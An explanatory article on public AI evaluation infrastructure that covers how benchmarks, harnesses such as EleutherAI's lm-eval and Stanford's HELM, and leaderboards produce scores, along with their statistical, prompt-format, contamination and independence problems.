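# Public evaluation infrastructure for AI: leaderboards, open test harnesses and government testing platforms

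## How a model gets a public score

Public evaluation of AI means testing models with shared tools and publishing the results, so that anyone can compare models. The basic tool is the *benchmark*, a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each question or task is an *item*. A *harness* is software that gives a model a benchmark's items, collects the outputs and scores them. A *leaderboard* is a public ranking of models by score, usually a web page. The company or group that made a model is its *developer*, and whoever runs the test and reports the result is the *evaluator*. Somebody also has to host the leaderboard, decide which models appear on it and pay for the computers.

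One organisation can do all of this, but often several share the work. The company Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a web page that ranked freely downloadable models from 2023 to 2025. It used a harness from the research group EleutherAI to run benchmarks from other teams. Different organisations may therefore be responsible for different problems with a score. A wrong answer key is a flaw in the benchmark, a program that misreads correct answers is a flaw in the harness, and a rule that lets one company enter ten models and another only one is the host's responsibility.

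Computer scientists ran shared tests long before chatbots existed. In 1992 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, and the Department of Defense started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly exercise for search systems. NIST supplies documents and search topics, participants run their own systems and send back ranked lists, and hired assessors, most of them retired intelligence analysts, judge whether the documents near the top are relevant. Soboroff and Awad (2026), in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*, counted 73 participating groups from 23 countries in 2025. To keep TREC from becoming a product contest, the organisers make participants sign an agreement that bans advertisements using the results and allows comparisons between systems only with a test of statistical significance. Language-model leaderboards, by contrast,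 are meant to rank named systems in public. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, gathered nine English language-understanding tasks on one website, where researchers uploaded their systems' answers and received a score for each task and an average that set their rank. A little over a year later the best system scored 88.4, against 87.1 for human non-experts, and Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) released a successor, *SuperGLUE*, with eight tasks, most of them new and harder.

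### From one question to a rank

GPQA Diamond, a standard test for leading models, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its makers started from 448 questions written by domain experts. For Diamond, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), they kept only questions that two independent experts both answered correctly and that most skilled non-experts got wrong. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out. Someone has to decide what counts as a hard question before any model runs, and GPQA's makers based this on what people find hard. Different questions can be hard for models. In data from 22 models, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* found only a weak relationship between the difficulty assigned by the question writers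 and the difficulty for the models.

Suppose one of the 198 items asks which of four molecules a reaction produces, and the correct answer is C. The harness inserts the question into a *prompt template*, a fixed text with slots for the question and the options. Whoever writes the template decides whether the options carry letters, whether the model should reason before it answers, and how it should mark its final choice. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) reports that some scores changed by more than 20 points between two common templates.

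The evaluator may also put a few solved examples before the real question so that the model can pick up the format. Practitioners call this *few-shot* prompting, and they call prompting without examples *zero-shot*. The evaluator chooses how many examples to use and which ones, and both choices can change the score.

Then the model responds, and the harness can read the response in two ways. In the first, the model writes text, as a chatbot would, and the evaluator sets the *temperature* (how much randomness goes into each word), the amount of reasoning the model may do, and the number of attempts. The evaluator also picks the company whose servers run the model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of government AI institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that different providers may serve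 the same model with materially different capabilities. It adds that outputs vary from run to run even at temperature zero.

The other way skips the writing. A language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. The harness can therefore compute how probable each of the four answers is as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable one as the model's choice. For an answer a with tokens a₁ to aₘ, after a question x, it adds up the logarithms:

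log P(a | x) = log p(a₁ | x) + log p(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log p(aₘ | x, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

Summing the logarithms of the token probabilities tends to favor short answers, because each logarithm is negative. For example, an answer of two tokens, each with probability 0.5, scores −1.39, while an answer of six tokens, each with probability 0.7, scores −2.14, so the short answer wins. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens gives −0.69 and −0.36, and the long answer wins. Harnesses offer both rules, and the choice can change which answer is recorded for the same model and question. Many companies that sell access to their models do not release these probabilities, so outside evaluators have only the written text.

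When a model responds in written text, the harness has to find the final answer in it, a step called *answer extraction*. If the model ends with "Answer: C", a simple pattern search finds the answer. If it ends with "so the third compound forms", the same search finds nothing, and the harness marks the response wrong even though the answer is correct. A looser search finds that answer but may also pick up a letter that the model mentioned only to reject it. The evaluator has to choose a pattern and decide how to handle refusals and answers that break off halfway.

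Multiple-choice answers are easier to score than free-form answers, which require the evaluator to judge whether two differently worded statements mean the same thing. Biderman and colleagues point out that the best automatic tools for this are the same models being tested. Many evaluators use a second model as the judge anyway. The government institutes' guide recommends checking such a judge against human verdicts on a sample.

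If the model attempts the item once, it scores 1 for C and 0 for anything else. With several attempts per item, the evaluator can average the scores, take the majority answer, or use *pass@k*, which counts an item as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits programming tasks, where a user can run the code and discard the failures. It makes no sense for four-option questions, because pure guessing would score about 68% at pass@4.

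The next step is averaging. The usual GPQA Diamond score is the share of its 198 questions that the model answered correctly. When a benchmark has several parts, its designers must also decide how to weight them. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, covers 57 subjects of unequal size. Its official script averages over all questions, and averaging the 57 subject scores instead shifts the result by several points. Wang and colleagues faced the same choice with the tasks in SuperGLUE and weighted them equally because, they wrote, they lacked "a fair criterion" for doing otherwise.

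Finally, the host sorts the models by average score and publishes the ranking. The host decides whether to run every model itself or accept developers' figures, which version of a model to list, and whether models with nearly equal scores share a rank. It can also be unclear which model was tested. TREC says its results should not be treated as product tests, partly because a company may enter a research prototype instead of the system it sells.

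Headlines that report a score leave out most of these choices. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the claim that GPT-5 "achieves 0.994 on MATH", a mathematics benchmark, to its source. The figure is accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported it. No binding standard governs any of these steps. In January 2026 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* still described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The international guide, from July 2026, asks evaluators to keep the full *log* of a run (the stored record of each prompt, output and score), along with the model version, provider, settings and code.

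### Sampling error

Suppose the model gets 80% of the 198 items right. It would probably score slightly differently on another 198 questions of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the textbook formula for estimating this variation. A score s on n independent items, each marked right or wrong, has a standard error of √(s(1−s)/n). Here that is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198), or about 2.8 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.6 points, to either side of the score, from about 74% to about 86%.

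That range is wide for a test on which each item is worth half a point. Adding items narrows it slowly, because halving the error takes four times as many. At the same 80% score, the interval is ±6.1 points for the 164 items of the programming benchmark HumanEval and ±1.1 points for a test of 5,000 items.

When two models score near 80% on GPQA Diamond, treating their scores as independent gives the difference a standard error of about 4 points, so the gap must be nearly 8 points to reach the conventional threshold of significance. Miller recommends subtracting the two models' scores question by question and calculating the standard error from those differences, which is more precise because models tend to get the same questions wrong. If the question scores have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold falls to about 5.6 points, or some 11 questions. Many models ranked next to each other on leaderboards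 differ by much less than that, so their order is little evidence of which is better.

Miller illustrates the point with two fictional models. One leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics benchmark with 5,000 items, and that lead is statistically significant. The other leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, but that lead could easily be chance. A reader who counts wins, or who looks for the biggest gap, would draw the wrong conclusion about which model is better.

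The formula can make the standard error too small or too large. It assumes that the items are independent, and in some benchmarks they are not. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. When Miller corrected for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

±5.6 points is too wide, though, for someone who only wants to know how a model does on these 198 questions. NIST calls that *benchmark accuracy* and distinguishes it from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. The only uncertainty in benchmark accuracy comes from the model's answers varying between runs, and repeated runs reduce it. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because the benchmark has only 198 questions, and repeated runs don't reduce that uncertainty.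 Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, which is what most people who consult a leaderboard care about.

Inconsistency between runs can also lead to very different conclusions about which models are better. Biderman and colleagues show this with two charts of OpenAI and Anthropic models on GPQA, one from a single run and the other with intervals from ten runs.

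### Contamination, saturation and hidden tests

Adding more items or runs does not correct for *contamination*, the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Contamination can happen without cheating, because benchmarks are usually on the open web and developers train their models on text from there. A model trained on the chemistry question and its answer can recall C without working anything out. Its score then overstates how well it would do on new questions, and the error bar does not reflect this.

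The usual defence is a *hidden test set*, which the evaluator keeps secret so that developers cannot train on it. Hiding only the answers helps; GLUE did this for several of its tasks and scored uploads on its own server. A stricter version hides the questions too. In July 2026 NIST (2026) launched a programme that tests volunteers' models on unseen data in a closed-off environment, expressly to reduce contamination. However, outsiders cannot check secret questions for flaws, and they must trust whoever has access to them.

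*Saturation* is the point at which top models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. A model that scores 95% on GPQA Diamond has missed only about ten questions, and the sampling interval is still ±3 points. A few errors in the answer key would matter as much as any real difference between the top models. The remedy is to write harder tests, as was done for GLUE, but questions at the edge of expert knowledge are slow and expensive to write. New benchmarks therefore tend to be small, which makes their sampling errors large.

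### Transparency, independence and neutrality

A leaderboard's trustworthiness involves at least three properties, and a platform can have any one of them without the others.

*Transparency* is how much outsiders can see of the test items, the code, the logs and the contracts between the evaluator and the developers. An evaluator can disclose some of these and not others. For example, it can deliberately keep its test items hidden but still publish its code and say who paid for the work. In practice, 96.5% of the publicly reported results that Reuel and colleagues collected lacked at least one of the settings that an outsider would need to repeat the test.

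*Independence* is an evaluator's freedom from payment, ownership or control by those it tests. A developer that tests its own model and publishes all the code is transparent but not independent. Developers ordinarily test their own models, and Biderman and colleagues complain that they in effect "grade their own homework". Cost encourages this, because long benchmark runs through a company's paid interface are expensive, and the cost falls hardest on independent researchers. Reuel and colleagues found that for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported any result.

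*Neutrality* is equal treatment of all tested models in access, rules and publication. Independence does not guarantee it. An evaluator that takes no industry money can still let one developer try the test privately first, or give one model more attempts than its rivals. A consortium funded by fees from the companies it ranks can still hold them all to the same published rules. Neutrality is the hardest of the three properties to check from outside. Readers can look up who funds a leaderboard, but they cannot tell from the ranking whether a developer had a private trial run unless the host discloses it.

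## 2020: EleutherAI's evaluation harness

In May 2020 OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which described its language model GPT-3 and gave scores on more than two dozen benchmarks. OpenAI did not release the code that had produced the scores, so anyone who wanted to compare a similar model with GPT-3 had to rebuild each test from the written description. Biderman and colleagues say the paper documented most of its set-up thoroughly, though it explained the scoring of multiple-choice answers only in an appendix.

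EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, formed online in the summer of 2020 to build open models like GPT-3. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the group's test code to 28 August 2020. The software became known as the Language Model Evaluation Harness, or lm-eval. In the project's guide, *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, Gao, Tow and colleagues recall that the original goal was to compare results with the GPT-3 paper. EleutherAI's *Evaluating LLMs* gives the broader reason that papers often left out the code or detail needed to repeat their tests, and small differences in code could change the scores. Shared software would give every model exactly the same inputs.

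Many of the benchmarks were also built for an earlier kind of use, in which a model first trained on the benchmark's own practice examples. They had no official way to put the questions to a model that simply continues a text, so each team invented its own. Biderman and colleagues compared a selection of well-known benchmarks with current practice and found that only MMLU and MATH were still run as their original papers described. Individual benchmarks also have oddities. Nearly every question in ARC, a set of school science questions, has four options, but one has five. Three of HumanEval's 164 programming problems lack the example tests that the others include.

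### Task files, back ends and versions

Each benchmark in lm-eval has a *task file*, a short text file of settings. Biderman and colleagues print an 18-line example for the easier half of ARC. It specifies the dataset, prompt template, answer options, correct answer and scoring rule. A researcher can change the prompt by editing one line. The file can also set where the solved examples for few-shot prompting come from. By default, lm-eval takes them from the benchmark's training questions, if there are any, and only as a last resort from other questions in the test itself.

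A *model back end* is the code that connects the harness to a model running on the evaluator's computer or a company's servers. It accepts text and returns text or probabilities. The harness treats a model and its *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens, as a single system, so the same task file works for models that split text differently. The choice of back end can still affect results, because vLLM, a program for running models quickly, sometimes gives different outputs from Hugging Face's standard software for the same model. EleutherAI treats the Hugging Face version as the reference and provides a script for comparing vLLM's outputs with it.

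After the model responds, the harness cleans up the response, compares it with the correct answer, combines any repeated attempts and averages over the items, according to the LM Evaluation Harness page *Concepts & Architecture*. By default, it also prints a standard error, which covers the choice of questions but not the variation between runs. EleutherAI acknowledged in the notes for version 0.4.2 that earlier versions had overstated the standard errors for groups of tasks such as MMLU.

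Each task file has its own version number, and the LM Evaluation Harness page *Task Configuration Reference* tells contributors to raise it after any breaking change. In the May 2026 release notes for *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026) list repairs that show why. In GPQA, a clean-up step had been corrupting answers that contained brackets, which are common in chemistry and mathematics. In RACE, a reading test, the prompt had left out the body of the question, so RACE scores from before and after the repair come from different tests under the same name.

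A bug in shared software therefore affects everyone who uses it, while the same bug in a private script would have damaged only one team's results. But outsiders can read and correct lm-eval's code, and two first-time contributors supplied the GPQA fixes.

### What the harness can request from a model

lm-eval makes three basic kinds of request: the probability of a given answer, the probability of a whole text, and free generation.

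To find the probability of a given answer, the harness appends the answer to the question and runs the model on the combined text. The model produces probabilities for the next token at every position, so one run gives the log probabilities of all the answer's tokens, which the harness adds up. A question with four written-out options needs up to four runs. If the options are the single letters A to D, one run is enough, because the model gives a probability for each letter at the same position.

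The sum still has to be turned into a choice. Suppose a question has two possible answers:

- Answer A has a log-probability of −6 and is 10 bytes long. (In English text, a byte is usually one character.)
- Answer B has a log-probability of −7.5 and is 25 bytes long.

Under raw scoring, the model's answer is A, because −6 is higher than −7.5. The model assigns A about 4.5 times the probability of B. Dividing by length gives −0.6 per byte for A and −0.3 for B, so the answer under per-byte scoring is B. lm-eval reports the raw result as "acc" and the per-byte result as "acc_norm".

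Dividing by the number of tokens, as in the previous section's example, makes it harder to compare models. One model's tokenizer may split answer B into five tokens and another's into eight, which changes the divisor, whereas the answer is 25 bytes long for both.

The raw score penalizes long answers, while the per-byte score can favor a long answer with a predictable ending. For example, after "the United States of", "America" adds seven bytes but barely lowers the answer's probability. A third method starts with the raw score and subtracts the log-probability the model gives the answer without seeing the question. If that log-probability is −7 for A and −12 for B, the question has raised A by 1 and B by 4.5, so B wins. This corrects for phrases that are common whatever the question. The GPT-3 paper used raw scores for some tasks, per-token scores for others and this third method for a few,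 so a team that guessed the wrong rule for a task could not reproduce the published number.

The probability of a whole text needs no questions at all. It measures how well a model predicts ordinary writing, usually expressed as *perplexity*. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token, and lower results are better. The tokenizer distorts comparisons here too. Suppose two models both give a 1,000-byte text a total log-probability of −700. If the first splits the text into 250 tokens, its perplexity is about 16. If the second splits it into 200, its perplexity is about 33, although it predicted the text equally well. Dividing by bytes instead, and converting to base-2 logarithms, gives both models 1.01 *bits per byte*. lm-eval reports measures of this kind so that models with different tokenizers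 can be compared.

Long documents pose another difficulty because a model can process only a limited number of tokens at once. lm-eval splits texts that exceed this limit into separate chunks. The first tokens of each chunk are hard to predict because the model has no earlier text to use, so models with longer limits have an advantage, since their texts are split into fewer chunks. Overlapping the chunks would reduce this advantage but require more computation, so EleutherAI kept them separate.

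In free generation, the model writes until it reaches a stopping point that the task file defines, and answer extraction follows.

### The Key Problem

Suppose a test asks which gas plants take in from the air to make sugar. One model writes "carbon dioxide", another "CO2", and a third "the gas that people breathe out". All three should be marked correct, but a program that looks for the words "carbon dioxide" accepts only the first. To recognize the others automatically, the evaluator needs a language model, which is the kind of system being tested. Biderman and colleagues call this the *Key Problem*.

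Biderman and colleagues describe three ways around this problem. The most common is to restrict the possible answers so that a simple program can check them, either by using multiple choice or by forcing the model to write in a fixed format. In a few fields, a program can test the answer itself, for example by running code that a model has written. But the benchmark then measures something narrower. Choosing "carbon dioxide" from four options is easier than producing it. Biderman and colleagues also cite research by Lyu and colleagues (2024) in which probability-based results on multiple-choice questions did not agree with results from written answers to such questions.

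Evaluators can instead keep the open answers and grade them automatically. Older grading formulas count the words and phrases that a response shares with a reference answer. They take little compute and give repeatable scores, but they would give "CO2" no credit if the reference answer were "carbon dioxide", because the two share no words. A language model used as a judge would mark "CO2" correct, but its own grading errors would affect the score.

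The remaining option is to pay people to grade. Experts handle differences in wording well, but they are slow and expensive. Human graders also make mistakes, especially when judging whether a statement is true. Biderman and colleagues think the best choice depends on the purpose and that the problem has no general solution. Their work concentrates on multiple choice, the approach they know best and the most common one in the literature.

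### Two prompt styles, two sets of scores

Multiple choice avoids the Key Problem but leaves open how to present the question. For ARC, the GPT-3 paper used a *cloze* style, in which the model sees only the question, followed by "Answer:", and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the full text of each option. The MMLU paper used a *letter* style, in which the model sees all the options, labeled A to D, and the evaluator looks at which letter it gives. Biderman and colleagues ran five models on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, in both styles. They also ran MMLU in the letter style and in a hybrid style that shows the lettered options but scores the full text of each answer. None of the prompts contained solved examples.

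| Model | ARC-Challenge, cloze | ARC-Challenge, letters | MMLU, hybrid | MMLU, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% | 27.6% | 24.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% | 29.1% | 25.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% | 48.3% | 58.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% | 59.7% | 67.1% |

The 95% intervals are at most ±2.9 points for ARC-Challenge and ±0.8 for MMLU, so most of the differences between styles are far too large to be due to chance. On ARC-Challenge, Mixtral-8x7B gains almost 25 points from the letter style, while Falcon-7B loses 14 and ends up close to the 25% expected from guessing. The cloze style hides the alternatives, so a strong model cannot compare them. The letter style requires a model to connect an option with its label, which the weaker models could not do reliably. The problem is clearest in EleutherAI's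 own model, GPT-NeoX-20B, which scored 72.4% on the easier half of ARC with the cloze style and 26.5% with letters. Biderman and colleagues concluded from its outputs that it was failing to follow the format.

They argue that the choice of prompt therefore affects rankings as well as scores, but their table is weak evidence for that. The five models rank in the same order on MMLU in both styles. On ARC-Challenge, only GPT-NeoX-20B and Falcon-7B change places, and their scores are too close to separate them in either style. Comparing scores from different styles is a greater danger. For example, setting Mistral-7B's letter score against Mixtral-8x7B's cloze score would put Mistral-7B, the smaller model, almost 16 points ahead, although it trails by 7 to 9 points when both use the same style.

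That kind of mix-up was a real risk. Biderman and colleagues found that the ARC scores published for Mixtral-8x7B and the largest Llama 2 model matched the letter style, not the cloze style, and they believe the developers used letters without documenting it. lm-eval had also changed its own practice, as versions before 0.4.0 used the hybrid for MMLU. In 2023, Hugging Face compared three programs for running MMLU and got three different sets of scores.

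The five models date from 2022 and 2023, and none was a chatbot trained to follow instructions. Current models seldom fail to name a letter when the prompt tells them to, so the collapse in Falcon-7B's and GPT-NeoX-20B's scores is a poor guide to how much format matters for the leading models of 2026. Format errors still occur. One of the May 2026 fixes was for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. When the harness arranged the prompt as a conversation, it had put the answers to the solved examples in the user's messages instead of the model's.

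The effect has also become easier to measure. The LM Evaluation Harness page *Prompt Formats* describes a feature of the coming version 0.5 that lets a user switch prompt formats by adding a word to the task's name. The built-in formats are letters, cloze, a written response that ends in a letter, and step-by-step reasoning. A developer or critic can run the same questions in all four and publish how much the scores differ.

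### Models that withhold their probabilities

The cloze and letter styles, as Biderman and colleagues ran them, both require the model's probabilities, which many companies withhold. The project's guide lists its connections to OpenAI's chat models and Anthropic's models as "no logprobs", meaning that the harness can test these models only through free generation.

To score an answer by probability, an evaluator needs the model's probability for text that the evaluator supplies. Probabilities that a company releases only for its model's own output are not enough. If the model writes "carbon dioxide", they do not include the probability of "nitrogen" or "oxygen" as complete answers. Perplexity cannot be calculated from them either, since it requires the probability of every token in an existing document.

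An outside evaluator comparing an open model with a closed one therefore has to either use written responses for both or trust the developer's own figures. Comparing a probability-based score for one with a generated score for the other would be a worse version of the mix-up between prompt styles.

Probability scoring is also a problem for reasoning models, even when their probabilities are available, because it measures the answer immediately after the question, while these models are meant to write out their working first. Since May 2026, lm-eval has blocked the use of a model's thinking mode with probability-scored tasks. Before that, according to Sutawika and colleagues, users could get a score from this faulty set-up without any warning. Inspect, the British government's test software from 2024, is instead designed around written responses and tasks with many steps.

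Probability scoring is still useful in model development. A small model, or one that has not yet learned to follow instructions, may be unable to write a usable answer but still give the correct option a higher probability than the wrong ones, so developers can use these probabilities to track progress during training. They are less informative about how a finished chatbot will perform for its users.

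### How to test, but not what to test

Biderman and colleagues say that the library should be "non-opinionated" about which benchmarks matter and opinionated about how to run them. They contrast this with projects such as Stanford's HELM, which prescribe specific benchmarks. Each lm-eval task comes with a recommended set-up, which users may change. The case for this approach is fairly strong, because a fixed list of tests goes out of date as models improve, and a medical researcher and a programmer need different tests. EleutherAI also trains models, so an official list from the group would have invited suspicion.

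However, a sound method does not prevent selective reporting. lm-eval includes more than 60 benchmarks. A developer could run all of them with the recommended settings and publish only the ten on which its model did best. Outsiders could reproduce every score and still get a false overall impression of the model. Biderman and colleagues recognize this danger when they discuss the "benchmark lottery", Dehghani and colleagues' (2021) term for how popular benchmarks come to define success for a whole field.

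The two questions are also hard to separate, because a choice of method can determine how good a model looks. GPT-NeoX-20B got a respectable score on ARC with cloze prompts but did no better than guessing with letters. Biderman and colleagues suggest that if the GPT-3 paper had made the letter style standard, EleutherAI might have concluded that the Pile, the dataset it had trained the model on, was worthless, and spent months looking for a fault that wasn't there.

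To choose a benchmark's recommended set-up, EleutherAI first looks for a procedure that people who *train* large models agree on. If there is none, it uses the benchmark's official code, and failing that, a procedure that people who evaluate models agree on. Biderman and colleagues give practical reasons for putting developers first. Developers are harder to persuade than evaluators, and they often keep their models private, so others must copy their methods to get comparable numbers. They also have early access to new models and tend to know how best to test them. Finally, they have enough influence that many users will follow them anyway.

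Even if all of this is true, the rule gives the companies and groups under test the most say in how the test works. If developers settled on a prompt style that raised their models' scores, the rule would make it the default for everyone. The project's guide describes the list as "guidelines and not rules". The stated aim is to limit the harm when people compare numbers across papers, which the maintainers discourage. That aim is reasonable for a tool that helps researchers reproduce published results, but less suitable for an independent check on developers' claims.

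### The project since the 2025 redesign

In December 2025 the maintainers reorganized the software. The basic package no longer installs the large programs that run models, so users add only the ones they need. Separate commands now run a test, list the available tasks and check a task file for errors. Users can also keep all the settings for a run in one file, which makes the exact set-up easier to share.

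Version 0.4.12 followed in May 2026 with new back ends and five new benchmarks, including tests of Russian text analysis and Japanese financial reasoning. Version 0.4.13 came out at the end of August. A trial version of 0.5 is also public. According to the LM Evaluation Harness *Migration Guide*, this version rebuilds the scoring code but accepts existing task files without changes.

The project depends on a small core team and a large, changing group of contributors. Only two people, Baber Abbasi and Lintang Sutawika, signed EleutherAI's notes for version 0.4.8 as the harness team. Abbasi also prepared the May 2026 release, which included work by 26 first-time contributors. According to the project's guide, NVIDIA, Cohere and dozens of other organizations use the software internally.

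Some contributors work for companies with a stake in the results. The May 2026 release notes credit people at Mistral AI, which develops models, and at IBM. A contributor with IBM in their username repaired the connection to IBM's Watsonx service. Outsiders can inspect each change line by line, but the funding is harder to trace because the release notes list some contributors' employers but not who pays for the maintainers' time.

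## 2022: Stanford's HELM and the attempt to measure everything at once

EleutherAI left its users to choose what to test. In November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) released an evaluation for which it chose the tests itself. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), starts from a list of the uses people might have for a language model and the qualities they might want in it. The team chose tests to cover as much of the list as it could and ran them on 30 models from 12 organizations. The list also made gaps in the tests visible, such as the lack of any in languages other than English.

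Before HELM, the published results of different models hardly overlapped. On average, a model had results for 17.9% of what became HELM's core tests. The original papers on Google's T5 and on an early Anthropic model had no datasets in common, and several other models had no public results. HELM raised the average to 96.0%, and technical problems with particular models prevented the remaining tests.

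### Sixteen scenarios and seven metrics

A HELM *scenario* is a task in a particular domain and language, such as answering questions about stories, together with the items that test it. Most earlier benchmarks measured accuracy and left matters such as toxicity to separate tests. Liang and colleagues tried to measure seven things in each of 16 core scenarios:

| Metric | What it covers |
|---|---|
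| Accuracy | How often the model is right, or how close its text comes to a reference answer |
| Calibration | Whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right |
| Robustness | Accuracy when the input contains typos and similar changes |
| Fairness | Accuracy when the wording changes, for example to another dialect |
| Bias | Stereotypes about social groups in the model's text |
| Toxicity | Abusive language in the model's text |
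| Efficiency | The time and computing power the model needs |

This gives a grid of 112 cells, of which the team filled 98. Another 26 scenarios covered narrower subjects, such as reasoning, disinformation and the repetition of copyrighted text, bringing the total to 42 scenarios.

For robustness and fairness, the team altered each item in several ways and counted the worst result, so a model got credit only if it handled every version. Some models did far worse on this measure. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, had the third-highest accuracy on NarrativeQA, a test about stories, at 72.6%, but its robustness score there was 38.9%. When Meta's OPT-175B had to identify toxic comments, its accuracy was about the same for comments that mentioned Black people (51.3%) and White people (50.8%), but with altered wording the figures fell to 8.8% and 24.3%. A leaderboard of accuracy alone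 would have shown neither problem. Across all the models and scenarios, though, accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated, so many of the extra measurements ranked the models in a similar order.

Liang and colleagues made 17.4 million queries for HELM. They spent $38,001 on fees for commercial models and used about 19,500 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time for the open ones. Few academic groups could repeat this for every new model.

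The HELM team published every prompt and output, so a reader who doubts a score can open the individual items and see whether the model was wrong or gave a correct answer in the wrong format.

All the models also got the same simple prompts, normally with five solved examples. The comparison was still not fully fair, because the choice between cloze and letter prompts mattered here too. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, OPT-175B scored 79.1% in the cloze style without examples and 30.2%, close to guessing, in the letter style with five. The better style also differed from model to model, which Liang and colleagues call "a fundamental challenge" for fair standardization. Tuning the prompt for each model would not solve this either, because the score would then partly measure the effort put into the prompt.

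### Ranking by mean win rate

With 16 scenarios, the team needed some way to get a single ranking. The scores come in different units, such as the percentage of correct answers for one scenario and a measure of word overlap for another, so a plain average is hard to interpret. HELM's answer was the *mean win rate*. In each scenario, it takes the share of the other models that a model beats, and then averages these shares over the scenarios:

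mean win rate of m = average over scenarios of (number of other models that m beats ÷ number of other models)

The weakness of this method is that a model's position depends on which other models are included. Suppose A and B are compared on three scenarios. A wins the first two and B wins the third, so A leads by 0.67 to 0.33. Then C and D are added, and the order is A, B, C, D in the first two scenarios and B, C, D, A in the third. B now leads A by 0.78 to 0.67, although A still beats B in two of the three scenarios.

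| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/3 | 3/3 | 0/3 | 0.67 |
| B | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 | 0.78 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.44 |
| D | 0/3 | 0/3 | 1/3 | 0.11 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed and A still beats B in two of the three scenarios. B gains because it beats C and D in all three scenarios, while A loses to both in the third.

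This happened in HELM's real results. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), a team at IBM Research, found in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* that the top two models, one from OpenAI and one from Cohere, changed places depending on whether the ranking included Cohere Medium, a weaker model. They expect such cases to be common, because developers often release a model in several sizes. The small version tends to have the same strengths as the large one but to be a little worse at everything, so the large one beats it in every scenario, while rivals beat it only in some. The ranking is badly designed because a developer could exploit this by entering many slightly damaged copies of its own model, though Perlitz and colleagues did not expect anyone to do so.

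Missing results can distort the ranking too, because the calculation skips any scenario for which a model has no score. A model with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 averages 0.6, but it would average 0.9 if nobody had run it on the third scenario.

Even without these problems, HELM could not reliably identify the best model. Perlitz and colleagues resampled the tests and estimated that a pair of models at the top would change places about 22% of the time. Counting every dataset separately, instead of grouping related ones into scenarios, reduced this to 14%. They concluded that discussing HELM's top model was "pointless", though the ranking did separate models that were a few places apart.

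### HELM's MMLU scores and the developers' own

HELM also served as a check on the scores developers published for their own models. In May 2024, Mai and Liang's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* compared HELM's scores with the developers' for 25 models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

Developers had reported MMLU scores in ways that made them hard to compare or verify. When Google introduced Gemini Ultra, it advertised a score of 90.04% next to the 86.4% OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. But Google had used an elaborate method with written reasoning, while GPT-4's score came from ordinary prompting with five examples. With ordinary prompting, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4. Other developers had not published their prompts, or had tested internal versions of their models that outsiders could not use.

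Mai and Liang ran every test question and required each model to write a letter from A to D. HELM's scores differed from the developers' by between −5.0 and +1.8 points. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer's score | HELM's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5% | 73.5% | −5.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 86.4% | 82.4% | −4.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1% | 56.6% | −3.5 |
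| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8% | 84.6% | −2.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.5% | 79.3% | −0.2 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 73.4% | 74.4% | +1.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 64.3% | 66.1% | +1.8 |

Differences of this size can reverse a comparison. Claude 2.1 was 5.1 points ahead of Qwen1.5 32B in the developers' figures but 0.9 points behind in HELM's.

All eight closed models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored lower in HELM than their developers had reported, by 3.1 points on average. Of the 17 open models, 13 scored slightly higher, and only Mistral 7B fell by more than 0.2 points. The companies with closed models may have published flattering numbers, knowing that nobody could repeat their tests exactly. HELM's format may also have put those models at a disadvantage, because it was designed for models that continue a text, while Claude and GPT-4 were available only as chat assistants. Claude 3 tended to respond in full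 sentences, so Mai and Liang had to add an instruction to answer with a single letter. For Claude 2, they had to rearrange the prompt because Anthropic's interface rejected the standard one. The two sets of scores are therefore not interchangeable, but it is unclear from the study how much of the difference the developers caused.

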